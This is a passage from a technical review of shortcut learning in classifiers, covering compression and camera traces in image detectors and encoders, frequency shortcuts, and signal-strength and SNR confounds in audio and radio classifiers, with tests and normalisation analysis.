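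The comparison may understate the benefit of matching. Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images to quality 96 for the matched detectors, but they appear to have tested the original detectors on uncompressed ones, where the shortcut still worked. The gain of about 11 points comes from matching compression, size and subject together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

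Accuracy did not rise everywhere. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion became about 7 points less accurate on images from Wukong, which also generates 512-pixel images, so their earlier accuracy on Wukong had depended partly on the shared image size.

Matching compression alone slightly improved transfer between generators, which is harder to explain. All eight subsets have the same difference in compression, so a detector that relies on it should already transfer well. Grommelt and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Detectors trained without the shortcut may have to learn traces that different generators share. Alternatively, because diffusion models trained on JPEG files reproduce patterns similar to JPEG traces, the original detectors may have learned to distinguish real traces from imitations, and that distinction may transfer poorly.

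### How later benchmarks deal with compression

Some later studies compress the generated half of GenImage before testing. *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* (Chen, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compressed it at quality 96 and tested eight published detectors. Average accuracy ranged from 50.3% for SAFE, no better than guessing, to 84.7% for DRCT. The two best detectors, DRCT and AlignedForensics, were both trained on generated copies of real photographs, which keeps the subject the same in both classes.

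Such copies can still differ from the originals in fine detail. They are often made by passing a photograph through the part of a generator that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Chen and colleagues found that the rebuilt copies had more high-frequency detail than the photographs, probably because JPEG compression had removed some from the photographs. SAFE detected 93% of the copies, but far fewer after Chen and colleagues deleted the highest frequencies. They conclude that SAFE had relied on the amount of fine detail, although the deletion may also have removed real generator traces.

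To remedy this, they replace the copy's highest frequencies with the photograph's, then blend some of the photograph's pixels into the copy. A detector trained on these images averaged 95.5% on the compressed GenImage, compared with 86.2% for the same network trained on plain copies.

Unequal compression can also distort the scores of detectors that never trained on the biased data. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors that need no training on labelled real and generated images. On the original GenImage files, one of them seemed to improve when the test images were heavily compressed. When all images were first saved at quality 95, this apparent gain fell from 0.022 to 0.011 in AUC, and almost all of the remaining gain came from BigGAN images. The ranking of the detectors did not change, so the format difference had not caused the main results.

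New test collections can have the same flaw. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports on a collection of real faces from FFHQ and faces generated by StyleGAN. In a sample of 250 images per class, all the real files used one table of JPEG step sizes and all the generated files used another, so a program could sort them from the file header alone. One detector reached an AUC of 0.996 on this collection, but it is unclear how much of that score comes from compression.

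Ricker and colleagues also applied their bias measure to six published detectors and found that none was unbiased under every transformation they tried, including compression, resizing and rotation. B-Free, a detector designed to avoid dataset bias, gave stable scores under light and moderate JPEG compression. Two others, AIDE and SPAI, increasingly classified compressed images as real. On one pair of datasets, AIDE's average accuracy rose with compression, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the bias.

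### Camera and processing traces in general-purpose networks

Many image systems build on an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, which other programs can use to classify or search. Before the experiments with planted JPEG settings, the same group tested 47 encoders for traces of how an image was taken and processed. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of encoder. Supervised encoders learn from class labels, vision-language encoders such as CLIP learn to match images with captions, and self-supervised encoders such as DINO learn from images alone.

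Ramos and colleagues processed ImageNet images in known ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each image's embedding. With the best vision-language encoders, the classifier was over 80% accurate at distinguishing six JPEG settings, where guessing gives 17%, and at distinguishing three degrees of sharpening or resizing. Accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders.

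They also tried to predict the camera's maker from Flickr photographs. They masked 95% of each picture so that the encoders could not infer the maker from its subject. Every vision-language encoder identified the maker more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing among nine makers.

The traces interfered with recognition when they were linked to the class. Ramos and colleagues classified each test image by the labels of the training images with the most similar embeddings. In one arrangement, only training images of the correct class shared the test image's JPEG setting, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. Accuracy differed considerably between the two for vision-language encoders and some supervised ones. It hardly changed when all the training images had a different setting from the test image, or when the settings were random.

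Camera type had a similar effect on image search. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture to search for its partner. One encoder found the partner almost every time when the other pictures in the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the search picture.

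*Invisible Shortcuts*, the 2026 study, looked for the origin of these traces in the training data. Stojnić and colleagues measured the link between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no link to 1 for a perfect one. The value was 0.047 in the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to compression and camera type, as expected, but the two datasets also differ in size and classes.

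Stojnić and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison using a collection of captioned web images, in which pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. They selected three sets of 6.4 million images, in which the link between topic and camera settings had a Cramér's V of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. Camera type interfered most with the networks trained on the set with the strongest link, and these networks were also the worst at recognising objects. There was no clear pattern in how well the embeddings predicted the camera settings.

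Two remedies reduced the sensitivity of a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. The first was augmentation during training, with random colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. The second was a correction layer, added after training, that changes the embeddings so that a classifier can no longer predict the JPEG setting from them. In the table, interference is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the favourable and unfavourable arrangements.

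| Measure | Guessing | Standard | Augmentation | Correction layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified | 16.7% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing identified | 33.3% | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera maker identified | 11.1% | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Interference from JPEG setting | – | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Interference from camera type | – | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
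| Objects recognised | 0.1% | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The correction layer was trained only on JPEG settings, but it also reduced the traces of resizing and camera maker. Neither remedy removed the traces completely, and using both lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The interference was small even before the remedies, considering how extreme the two arrangements are.

Augmentation also raised the network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. Stojnić and colleagues attribute such gains to the weaker traces, but training on grey and blurred pictures could help with sketches directly.

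Sensitivity to these traces can help detect generated images. A simple detector was right 57% of the time on average when it used embeddings from the standard network, and it did better with embeddings from the networks trained on data where JPEG compression had been deliberately and strongly linked to the labels.

### Frequency shortcuts

A network can sometimes recognise a class from a few spatial frequencies, which describe how quickly brightness varies across an image. Smooth areas consist mostly of low frequencies, while fine textures consist mostly of high ones. Multiplying all pixel values by a constant scales the strength of every frequency equally, so a frequency shortcut does not depend on overall strength. Compression and resizing can create a frequency shortcut because they remove mainly high frequencies.

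Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio searched for such frequencies in four networks trained on ImageNet (*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, 2025). They divided the spectrum into large patches, kept a random 60% of them and measured how well the network still recognised each class. They repeated this with many random selections, kept the best ones for each class and divided the patches in those into smaller ones. After six rounds, about 5% of the spectrum was left (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

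They count a class as having a shortcut if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its test images from these frequencies alone. The table shows how many of the 1,000 classes passed each of three thresholds.

| Network | Over 10% recognised | Over 50% recognised | Over 90% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 343 | 22 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 421 | 33 | 1 |
| ViT-B (a vision transformer) | 520 | 54 | 1 |
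| CCT (a transformer with convolutional layers) | 781 | 142 | 3 |

Strong frequency shortcuts were therefore rare, and weak ones were common. The strongest in ResNet-18 was for window screens. The network recognised 66% of them in complete images and 94% when the images contained only the selected frequencies. The higher figure may instead be an artefact of the filter. If filtering leaves a grid-like pattern in any picture, the network might label almost everything a window screen, and Wang and colleagues did not count how often it mistook other objects for window screens.

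A network that can recognise a class from a few frequencies may still use the rest of the image. CCT had the most shortcut classes, but its accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur and similar corruptions was 58%, compared with 49% for ResNet-50. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. Wang and colleagues suggest that CCT used the selected frequencies without neglecting other features.

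The shortcuts' effect on accuracy depended on the test images. The networks were generally more accurate on shortcut classes than on others when the images kept their natural textures, including in tests with noise and blur. This advantage largely disappeared on sketches, and the networks were less accurate on shortcut classes than on others in a collection of paintings, cartoons and toys. Some of the difference may come from the classes themselves, since objects with a distinctive texture are easier to recognise in photographs and lose more of their recognisable detail when an artist redraws them.

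## How can one test whether a classifier relies on signal strength?

The most direct test is to change a recording's gain or noise without changing its content, and check whether the classifier's answers shift towards the class that had that signal strength in training. Two easier checks come first, because they show whether the data contain a usable cue. A crossed test set takes the most work, and measures how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on the cue.

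### The strength-only baseline

A developer can start by measuring the level and SNR of every example and plotting them by class. Rubio and colleagues did this for eleven acoustic properties of the ASVspoof databases. They compared genuine and fake clips using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. They calculated the divergence separately for the training and evaluation data to find cues that separate the classes only in training.

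If the labels are ratings instead of classes, one can measure how strongly they correlate with signal strength. *PathBench* (2026), a benchmark for rating how intelligible disordered speech is, compares estimated SNR with listeners' ratings. The correlation was weaker than 0.3 in most settings but reached 0.69 for single words in one database.

The next step is a strength-only baseline, a simple classifier that receives only the strength or SNR of each example. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, built one for ASVspoof 2019. They estimated the SNR w of each training clip, fitted a distribution to each class, and scored every test clip by

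ℓ = log [p(w | genuine) / p(w | fake)]

The equal error rate (EER) was 34%. A dataset builder should hope for 50%, which is chance level. If the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an EER of 34% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72. The proportion of non-speech gave an EER of 20%.

A successful baseline shows that the cue is available, but the network may not use it. Sahidullah and colleagues also modelled the scores of AASIST, a neural detector, as a sum of several effects, including the clip's class and its ℓ. The two classes differed by 9.5 points, while raising ℓ by one unit changed the score by less than 0.2. AASIST therefore seems to have made little use of SNR. But their model also gave each type of fake its own offset, which could have accounted for part of an SNR effect.

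Even if a baseline is as accurate as the network, the network may not rely on the same information. Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, trained a network to distinguish mutant mice from controls in skull scans from 23 studies. The network was 87.2% accurate, and a classifier that knew only which study each scan came from was 87.4% accurate. As they point out, one can't tell from these figures how much of the network's accuracy comes from recognising the study, because anatomy and study predict the same labels.

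A more revealing breakdown by study showed that the network labelled 68% of the controls as mutants when they came from studies that also supplied mutants, but only 4% when they came from collections of controls alone. To test for reliance on signal strength in a similar way, one can sort the test examples into narrow bands of signal level and compare the classifier's results for each class within each band.

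A baseline can also succeed for a legitimate reason. *XPPG-PCA* (2025) notes that estimated SNR can track the severity of a speech disorder because disordered speech distributes its energy differently from typical speech. A baseline at chance level does not rule out a shortcut either, since two classes can have the same SNR but different types of noise.

### Removing the intended feature

The second check is to remove the intended feature and measure the remaining accuracy, as Schu and colleagues did when they kept only the pauses between words. For radio signals, a developer can replace each recording with Gaussian noise of the same average power, which leaves strength as the only difference between the classes. Shuffling the samples of each recording is less thorough, because some types of modulation have a constant amplitude and others don't, and shuffling preserves that difference. Similarly,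 shuffling the pixels of an image preserves its colours as well as its brightness and contrast.

Like the baseline, a new network trained on the stripped examples shows which cues the data still contain. To learn about the original network, the developer has to run it on the stripped examples without retraining. If the network still identifies the classes, it can use the remaining cues. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the stripped examples are unlike its training data.

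### Changing gain and noise

In the example of the two radios, type A arrived at 16 units of power and type B at 1 unit, with 0.1 units of noise. Turning an A recording down by 12 dB reduces its total power to about 1 unit, so a classifier with a threshold at 4 units now labels it B. Turning a B recording up by 12 dB makes the classifier label it A. A classifier that uses only waveform structure gives a recording the same label at every gain. The developer should keep the adjusted recordings within the range of levels in the training data and avoid clipping, which occurs when amplified samples exceed the largest value the file can store.

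Changing the gain does not change the SNR, so testing for an SNR shortcut requires adding noise. Adding 1.5 units of noise to an A recording lowers its SNR from 22 to 10 dB, the same as B's. It also raises the total power from 16.1 to 17.6 units, so the developer should then scale the recording back to 16.1 units. Raising B's SNR to 22 dB instead requires a cleaner recording, because software cannot remove noise without altering the signal.

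A fall in accuracy at low SNR does not by itself show that a classifier relies on signal strength, because noise makes the task harder. Suppose a classifier uses only the intended feature, and each class's mean lies two standard deviations from the threshold. The classifier is then right 98% of the time. If all the variation comes from noise, raising the noise power by 6 dB doubles the standard deviation and lowers accuracy to 84%.

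Rubio and colleagues faced this ambiguity when they added noise at an SNR of 5 dB to both genuine and fake test clips. The detection cost, a weighted measure of errors, rose about sixfold for a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 and about fiftyfold for one trained on that data plus ASVspoof 5. They suspect that the second detector had become sensitive to the energy differences in its training data, but they acknowledge that noise can hide real traces of synthesis. Changing the peak level, which does not hide those traces, at most about doubled the second detector's cost. Both detectors started from very low costs, so even small increases produce large ratios.

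The direction of the errors is more informative than their number. In the 84% example, the errors are split evenly between the classes. If a network has learned that noisy recordings belong to class B, added noise will make it misclassify As as Bs, while it still classifies Bs correctly. Some classifiers can show the same one-sided shift because they default to one class whenever they find no clear structure. The developer can test for this by training a second copy on data with the link between noise and class reversed. If the link caused the shift, the shift should reverse too, as it did when Ricker and colleagues planted opposite compression cues in images.

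Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, measures such shifts in text classifiers. Klein trained simple classifiers on the internal states of language models to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Klein then used a language model to change only the gender in each test biography. The measure is how far the classifier's score moves towards the occupation associated with the new gender in training, divided by the average score gap between the two occupations.

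Among 65 classifiers with practically equal AUCs for one language model, the shift ranged from 9% to 42% of the gap, so the difference could not be predicted from accuracy. Training without the link between gender and occupation removed most of the shift. As a placebo, Klein also replaced neutral words with synonyms, which barely changed the scores. For audio, delaying the recording by a few milliseconds might be a suitable placebo. The average absolute change is also worth reporting, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the mean.

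### Crossed test sets

Suppose that strength matches the class in 95% of training examples, with strong recordings usually belonging to class A and weak ones to class B. If a is a classifier's accuracy on test examples where strength matches the class, b its accuracy on the others, and m the share of matching examples in the test set, then

accuracy = m × a + (1 − m) × b

A pure strength rule has a = 100% and b = 0%. A classifier that uses only the intended feature and is 80% accurate has a = b = 80% if both groups are equally difficult. The third classifier in the table uses both cues, with a = 95% and b = 45%.

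| Classifier | Similar to training (m = 95%) | Balanced (m = 50%) | Reversed (m = 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Intended feature only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 92.5% | 70% | 47.5% |

On data similar to the training set, the classifier that uses only the intended feature looks the worst of the three. The difference a − b measures reliance on strength, and a balanced set is enough to calculate it if the developer reports the two groups separately. A reversed set alone can mislead because, as Klein notes, a score that follows the nuisance variable in the opposite direction ranks every example in fully reversed data correctly.

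The two groups can be equally difficult even when weak examples are harder than strong ones. Suppose a classifier without a shortcut is right on 90% of strong examples and 70% of weak ones, whatever their class. With equal numbers of A and B, the matching group contains strong As and weak Bs, and the other group contains weak As and strong Bs, so accuracy averages 80% in both. The groups differ in difficulty if one class is more common or more affected by noise. For example, if accuracy on B stays at 90% even when the signal is weak, accuracy rises to 90% in the matching group and remains at 80% in the other, which could be mistaken for a mild shortcut. Reporting accuracy for all four combinations of class and strength makes this visible.

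An ordinary test set already contains some of the evidence. Among 1,000 examples, 50 would have a signal strength that is unusual for their class. An accuracy of 80% on those 50 has a margin of error of about 11 points, which is precise enough to detect a classifier that relies only on strength, but not one that relies on it partly. The margin is wider if the examples come from only a few recordings. The test recordings should also be separate from the training recordings, as Shulman recommends. To add the missing combinations of class and strength, the developer can record a B nearby and an A far away, or alter existing recordings by computer.

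When a variable can't be edited, careful selection of test examples can sometimes vary it independently of the label. Sahidullah and colleagues tested a system that decides whether two speech samples come from the same speaker. The equal error rate was 0.39% when both samples in each same-speaker pair came from one recording, and 2.63% when they came from different recordings. The different-speaker pairs were the same in both tests. Part of the rise may reflect real changes in a person's voice between recordings.

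Crossed data can also help a developer choose between classifiers. In the experiment with surgeons and nurses, Klein selected classifiers by their performance on biographies that went against the usual link. This reduced the average shift for one language model from 22% to 13% of the gap, while the AUC fell by only 0.001.

### Planting the cue in anti-spoofing data

Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, created crossed tests for detectors of fake speech by planting the cues themselves. They altered all the clips of one class in ASVspoof 2019 in one of five ways:

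- adding white noise at a random SNR between 0 and 30 dB
- compressing the clip as an MP3
- rescaling it to a random loudness within an 18 dB range
- replacing some of the non-speech with zeros
- applying μ-law coding, a coarse rounding of the samples

They trained detectors on the altered data, then altered either the same class or the opposite class in the test set. Sahidullah and colleagues added a control to the experiment that left the training data unaltered and altered both test classes. The table gives their EERs in per cent for AASIST and a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), an older statistical method. Where there are two figures, the first is for altering genuine clips in training and the second for altering fake ones.

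| Alteration | GMM: same class | GMM: opposite class | GMM: control | AASIST: same class | AASIST: opposite class | AASIST: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0, 0.0 | 100.0, 100.0 | 52.6 | 0.2, 0.0 | 99.8, 100.0 | 14.7 |
| MP3 | 0.0, 0.0 | 100.0, 97.9 | 44.8 | 0.9, 0.5 | 36.0, 36.0 | 3.7 |
| Zeros in non-speech | 2.4, 0.6 | 81.7, 90.5 | 65.1 | 1.3, 0.6 | 1.9, 27.1 | 1.6 |
| μ-law coding | 0.4, 0.4 | 78.8, 82.0 | 8.3 | 2.0, 1.6 | 2.3, 1.6 | 1.8 |
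| Loudness | 7.6, 7.8 | 8.4, 9.0 | 8.7 | 2.2, 1.3 | 7.8, 9.9 | 2.3 |

Noise was a nearly perfect cue. When it switched to the opposite class, the EER approached 100%, so reversing every answer would have made the detectors almost perfect. A harder task normally pushes the EER towards 50%, and AASIST's control reached only 14.7%. The planted cue therefore explains the gap between 14.7% and nearly 100%.

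The control also shows that a one-sided shift can occur without a planted link. AASIST trained on the original clips had an EER of 13.3% when only the genuine test clips had noise and 1.1% when only the fake ones did. Noise evidently made clips seem more fake. Either the original data already linked noise to fakes, or the detector treats damaged speech as fake. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

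Loudness had much less effect, possibly because each altered clip received a random loudness, so the altered class could overlap considerably with the unaltered one. A constant difference of 10 dB between the classes would be a stronger cue, but neither experiment included one. AASIST's training also included RawBoost, which adds random distortions to the audio and may have weakened some cues. The 2023 paper reports EERs of 21% and 24% for loudness on the opposite class, but it gives identical figures for two networks, probably because of a copying error.

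These experiments show what a detector will learn when the cue is present, but not whether a detector trained on the original data relies on it. They are useful for checking a test for shortcuts, because a test that misses a planted shortcut is unlikely to find a natural one.

### Locating the shortcut

OSCAR, a method for finding which parts of an image a shortcut involves, compares three networks (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*). The first is the one under test, the second learns the same task from balanced data, and the third learns to predict the suspected nuisance variable. An attribution method estimates how much each pixel influences each network's output. OSCAR then divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by influence for each network, and calculates the partial correlation between the first and third networks'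 rankings. This measures the agreement that remains after removing whatever the second network's ranking can explain.

They tested this on CelebA face photographs, again with blond hair as the target and gender as the shortcut. The training set had 4,975 images in each of the two common combinations and 25 in each of the rare ones. The partial correlation for ResNet-50 was about 0.96, but it fell as they added examples of the rare combinations and eventually became negative. On chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the target and sex as the shortcut, the partial correlation started at about 0.9 and fell towards zero.

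They also found that a simple classifier could predict gender from the network's internal features almost equally well after skewed training (AUC 0.98) and balanced training (0.97), although the balanced network was much more accurate on its worst group. Decoding signal strength from a network's internal features is therefore not evidence that the network's answers depend on signal strength.

Using the maps to repair the networks gave mixed results. When Achara and colleagues reduced the influence of the suspect regions, ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on faces rose from 21% to 75%. On X-rays it rose only from 26% to 30%, and for another network it fell slightly. They suggest that fluid is hard to target by region because its position varies between X-rays. Overall brightness would be even harder to locate because it affects every pixel. OSCAR also needs roughly aligned images, labels for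 the nuisance variable and enough balanced data to train its second network. A developer who has such data could run a crossed test directly.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, developed a method for audio that needs no labels for the suspected cue. They mask short stretches of a clip to measure how much each influences the classifier, then silence all but the most influential tenth. Six audio-language models, which produce text about sounds, describe the remaining audio. A language model condenses the descriptions from 30 clips per class into recurring concepts, and a concept counts if at least three of the six models support it.

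The method was tested on classifiers trained with a companion sound in every clip of the target class. The score in the table is the average of two recalls, one for the target class and one for all other classes combined.

| Target | Companion in training | Score with companion | Score without | Companion-related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
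| Car | Male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The first four drops in score were statistically significant, so Bolaños and colleagues count those shortcuts as learned. The method identified three of them and gave no false positive for the dog classifier. Part of the drop for birds is due to differences in clip difficulty, since a classifier trained without wind also scored 8 points higher on the windy clips.

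Missing the wind matters most for signal strength, because wind is the accompanying sound that most resembles steady background noise. Only one of the six audio-language models named it, and the method requires three to agree. A difference in gain would probably be even harder to find this way, because it affects the whole clip, so no short stretch stands out, and because the captions describe which sounds are present, not how strong the recording is.

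## Does normalising each example remove the shortcut?

Normalising each example removes differences in gain but not in signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If one class has noisier recordings than another, a classifier can still tell the classes apart after scaling. In the calculation below, a rule based on SNR alone gives the right class about 93% of the time even though every recording has the same power.

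### What each formula cancels

To normalise an example, a developer divides all its samples by some measure of their size. Standardising subtracts the mean first. In the formulas below, x is the original example, y is the normalised one, and abs(x) is the absolute value of each sample.

| Method | Formula | Does gain cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit power | y = x / √mean(abs(x)²) | Yes |
| Peak | y = x / max(abs(x)) | Yes |
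| Median absolute deviation (MAD) | y = x / median(abs(x − median(x))) | Yes |
| Standardising by example | y = (x − μ) / σ, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that example | Yes |
| Standardising by dataset | y = (x − μ_D) / σ_D, with the mean and standard deviation of the whole training set | No |

Turning up the gain multiplies every sample by a constant *a*. In the first four rows, the divisor grows by the same factor, so *a* cancels. Sound and radio waves average about zero, so standardising each example is nearly the same as scaling it to unit power.

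Dividing the whole dataset by a single scale does not remove differences in gain between recordings. In the example of the two radios, the total power was 16.1 units for type A and 1.1 for type B. With equal numbers of each, the average power is 8.6. Dividing every sample by √8.6 gives powers of 1.87 and 0.13, which are still 11.7 dB apart. The classifier's threshold moves from 4 units to 0.47. Developers of image networks commonly standardise by dataset, which leaves a difference in overall brightness between classes in place.

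Wei and Wu (2026), in *Attributing Preprocessing Invariance in Spectral Foundation Models*, prove that standardising each example removes its gain and offset and nothing else. Standardising subtracts a value m(x) from an example x and divides the result by s(x). If two examples x and y both become z, then x = s(x)z + m(x) and y = s(y)z + m(y). Eliminating z gives y = (s(y)/s(x))x + c, with c a constant, so y must be a scaled and shifted copy of x. Any other difference survives, including a gain that varies with frequency, such as that of a microphone that boosts high notes.

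Wei and Wu trained small networks on Raman spectra, which record the light scattered by a material, and randomly changed the gain and offset during training. When they made these changes after normalisation, the networks became much less sensitive to them. The shift that a change caused in the internal features, relative to their size, fell from 0.334 to 0.041. When they made the changes before normalisation, the shift stayed at 0.336, because normalisation removed the variation before the spectra reached the networks. The training loss fell smoothly in both cases, so it did not reveal the problem.

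For the same reason, a network that normalises its input will pass a gain test whatever it has learned. Wei and Wu recommend checking whether a recording and an altered copy still differ after normalisation. If they don't, the test provides no information about the network.

### How often to rescale

The divisor should come from a stretch of signal with constant gain. In the Wi-Fi experiments by Portner and colleagues, automatic gain control could change the level between packets. The inputs to the networks that failed on other receivers had already been standardised, feature by feature, across all the examples from a receiver, but this could not undo the changes between packets.

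Dividing each packet by its own mean amplitude raised accuracy to more than 82% for every pair of receivers, and to more than 95% for most. Standardising each example as a whole was less effective, probably because one divisor cannot correct a gain that changes within the example. Three other network designs showed the same pattern.

### Why the signal-to-noise ratio survives

Suppose a recording is the sum of a signal with power S and noise with power N. Dividing every sample in the recording by c changes these powers to S/c² and N/c², so their ratio is still S/N. This holds however c is calculated and however much it differs between recordings.

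Scaling can turn a difference in signal level into a difference in noise level. Before scaling, both radios had the same noise power, 0.1 units. After scaling to unit power, the noise is 0.1/16.1 = 0.006 in recordings of A and 0.1/1.1 = 0.091 in recordings of B. The noise in B is 11.7 dB stronger, which equals the gap in total power that the scaling removed. A network can measure this noise wherever the signal is absent, such as in an unused frequency range or a pause.

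We can test this cue on the earlier recordings of 128 complex Gaussian samples, where a threshold on raw power was right 97% of the time. The 64 empty frequency bins have a mean power of 1, and the 64 occupied bins have a mean power of 3 in the weaker class (0 dB) and 5 in the stronger (3 dB).

Let R be the power in the empty half divided by the power in the occupied half. Scaling divides both halves by the same number, so R does not change. R is about 1/3 in the weaker class and 1/5 in the stronger class.

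The next step is to find how much R varies between recordings. The power in one bin has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the average over 64 bins has a relative standard deviation of 1/√64, or 12.5%. A small relative error in a quantity changes its natural logarithm by about the same amount. The logarithm of each half's power therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.125. The halves are independent, so:

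Standard deviation of ln R: √(0.125² + 0.125²) = 0.177

Distance between the classes: ln 5 − ln 3 = 0.511

A threshold halfway between the classes lies 0.255, or 1.44 standard deviations, from each. If the distributions are bell curves, it classifies about 93% of examples correctly. Its accuracy is about 76% with 32 samples and 99.8% with 512.

Unit-power scaling therefore lowers a classifier's accuracy by only about four percentage points here, provided that the classifier learns to compare the two halves of the band. The ratio of power between the halves is also a more reliable cue than raw power, because variations in amplification cancel out of the ratio but make a threshold on raw power much less accurate.

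Scaling each recording to unit power removes the shortcut completely in the special case where the signal, like the noise, is Gaussian and fills the whole band evenly. Signal and noise then differ only in power, so a scaled recording has the same distribution at every SNR. Most real signals have more structure. For example, if the signal has a constant amplitude, the variance of the samples' power divided by the square of its mean is 0.75 at 0 dB and 0.56 at 3 dB, and scaling changes neither number.

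Networks pick up SNR without being trained to. In *Classification of Radio Signals Using Truncated Gaussian Discriminant Analysis*, Persons, Wong and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise four types of modulation in simulated signals with SNRs from 0 to 20 dB. The network's internal features followed different distributions at different SNRs, so the researchers could estimate the SNR from them. Similarly, speech classifiers whose features probably carried no absolute level still identified nearly all the dysarthric speakers from their pauses.

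### Scaling before or after mixing

When a developer makes examples by adding a signal to noise, the order of mixing and scaling matters. In *Dolphin broadband transient vocalization detection in impulsive ambient noise*, Vishnu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a case where scaling at the wrong stage produced an energy gap between the classes.

TRIDENT is designed to detect the clicks, buzzes and burst pulses of dolphins around Singapore, where snapping shrimp fill the water with similar short, sharp sounds. It is a convolutional network with only 5,362 parameters. It takes half a second of waveform (22,050 samples) and predicts whether a dolphin is present.

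Vishnu and colleagues had few recordings of local dolphins for training, so they took dolphin sounds from pools and archives, most of them clean, and added them to noise recorded under water. The negative examples were noise without dolphins, including some boat sounds that the detector had mistaken for dolphins. The positive examples in the test set were real recordings, mostly with a low SNR.

They defined the SNR as 20 × log₁₀(peak of dolphin sound / RMS level of noise), using the peak because a click is loud but too short to add much average power. They mixed clicks at 15.6 to 35.6 dB and the other sounds at 20.4 to 40.4 dB. With this definition, the detector found 84.4% of the dolphin examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 81.5% when they used the signal's RMS level.

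Let s be the dolphin sound, n the noise and m the measure used as the divisor. The two ways of scaling the examples are:

- by the noise alone: (s + n) / m(n) for positives and n / m(n) for negatives
- after mixing: (s + n) / m(s + n) for positives and n / m(n) for negatives

Scaling by the noise alone sets the noise to the same level in both classes, so adding the dolphin sound tends to give positives more energy than negatives. A detector can then get many examples right without learning what a dolphin sounds like. Scaling after mixing reduces the energy gap because the dolphin sound also increases the divisor.

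Vishnu and colleagues plotted the RMS levels of both classes. The classes showed a pronounced gap when the examples were scaled by the noise alone, and overlapped much more when they were scaled after mixing, using the MAD. Vishnu and colleagues adopted the second method but report no accuracy for a detector trained with the first. The plots show that the cue was available, but its effect on the detector is unknown.

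A classifier that relied on energy would probably have failed at sea, where shrimp and boats also produce plenty of energy. An older method that detects bursts of energy had an AUC of 0.30 on the test set, which is worse than guessing.

Scaling by the MAD doesn't fully remove the energy gap, especially for clicks. Suppose the noise has a power of 1, and clicks take up 1% of the samples and add an average power of 1 over the whole window. The table shows what remains after scaling, in units where a pure-noise example has a power of 1.

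| Scaling | Total power with clicks | Noise power between clicks |
|---|---|---|
| By the noise alone | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| To unit power, after mixing | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| By the MAD, after mixing | about 1.95 | about 0.98 |

The MAD depends on the middle of the distribution, so a few large samples hardly change it, and dividing by it leaves the extra energy in place. Unit-power scaling removes the extra energy but halves the noise between the clicks, and a detector could use that difference instead. No single divisor can equalise both the energy and the noise level. The improvement that Vishnu and colleagues saw may come mainly from buzzes and burst pulses, which fill more of the window. They also don't specify which measure the earlier method used, so it may not have been the MAD.

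During training, they also multiplied each normalised example by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, a range of 3.5 dB. Because this scaling comes after normalisation, it isn't cancelled, and it should make the network less sensitive to small differences in level.

A network can still detect signals when each example is scaled after the signal and noise are mixed. Erdmann, Schlüter and Šmída (2019), in *Classification and Recovery of Radio Signals from Cosmic Ray Induced Air Showers*, added simulated radio pulses to noise and divided each trace by its own standard deviation, which gave the classes equal power. Their network still found about 90% of the pulses whose peak was more than three times the RMS level of the noise, with false alarms in fewer than 0.2% of the noise traces.

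### What recent radio models remove

Developers of large radio models also normalise each example, but the reasons they give don't always match the formulas they use. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* describes PlanFormer, a model trained on recordings of 39 transmitters. Its developers add noise at a random SNR between −10 and 100 dB, then scale each signal to unit power so that the model cannot learn spurious links with absolute power.

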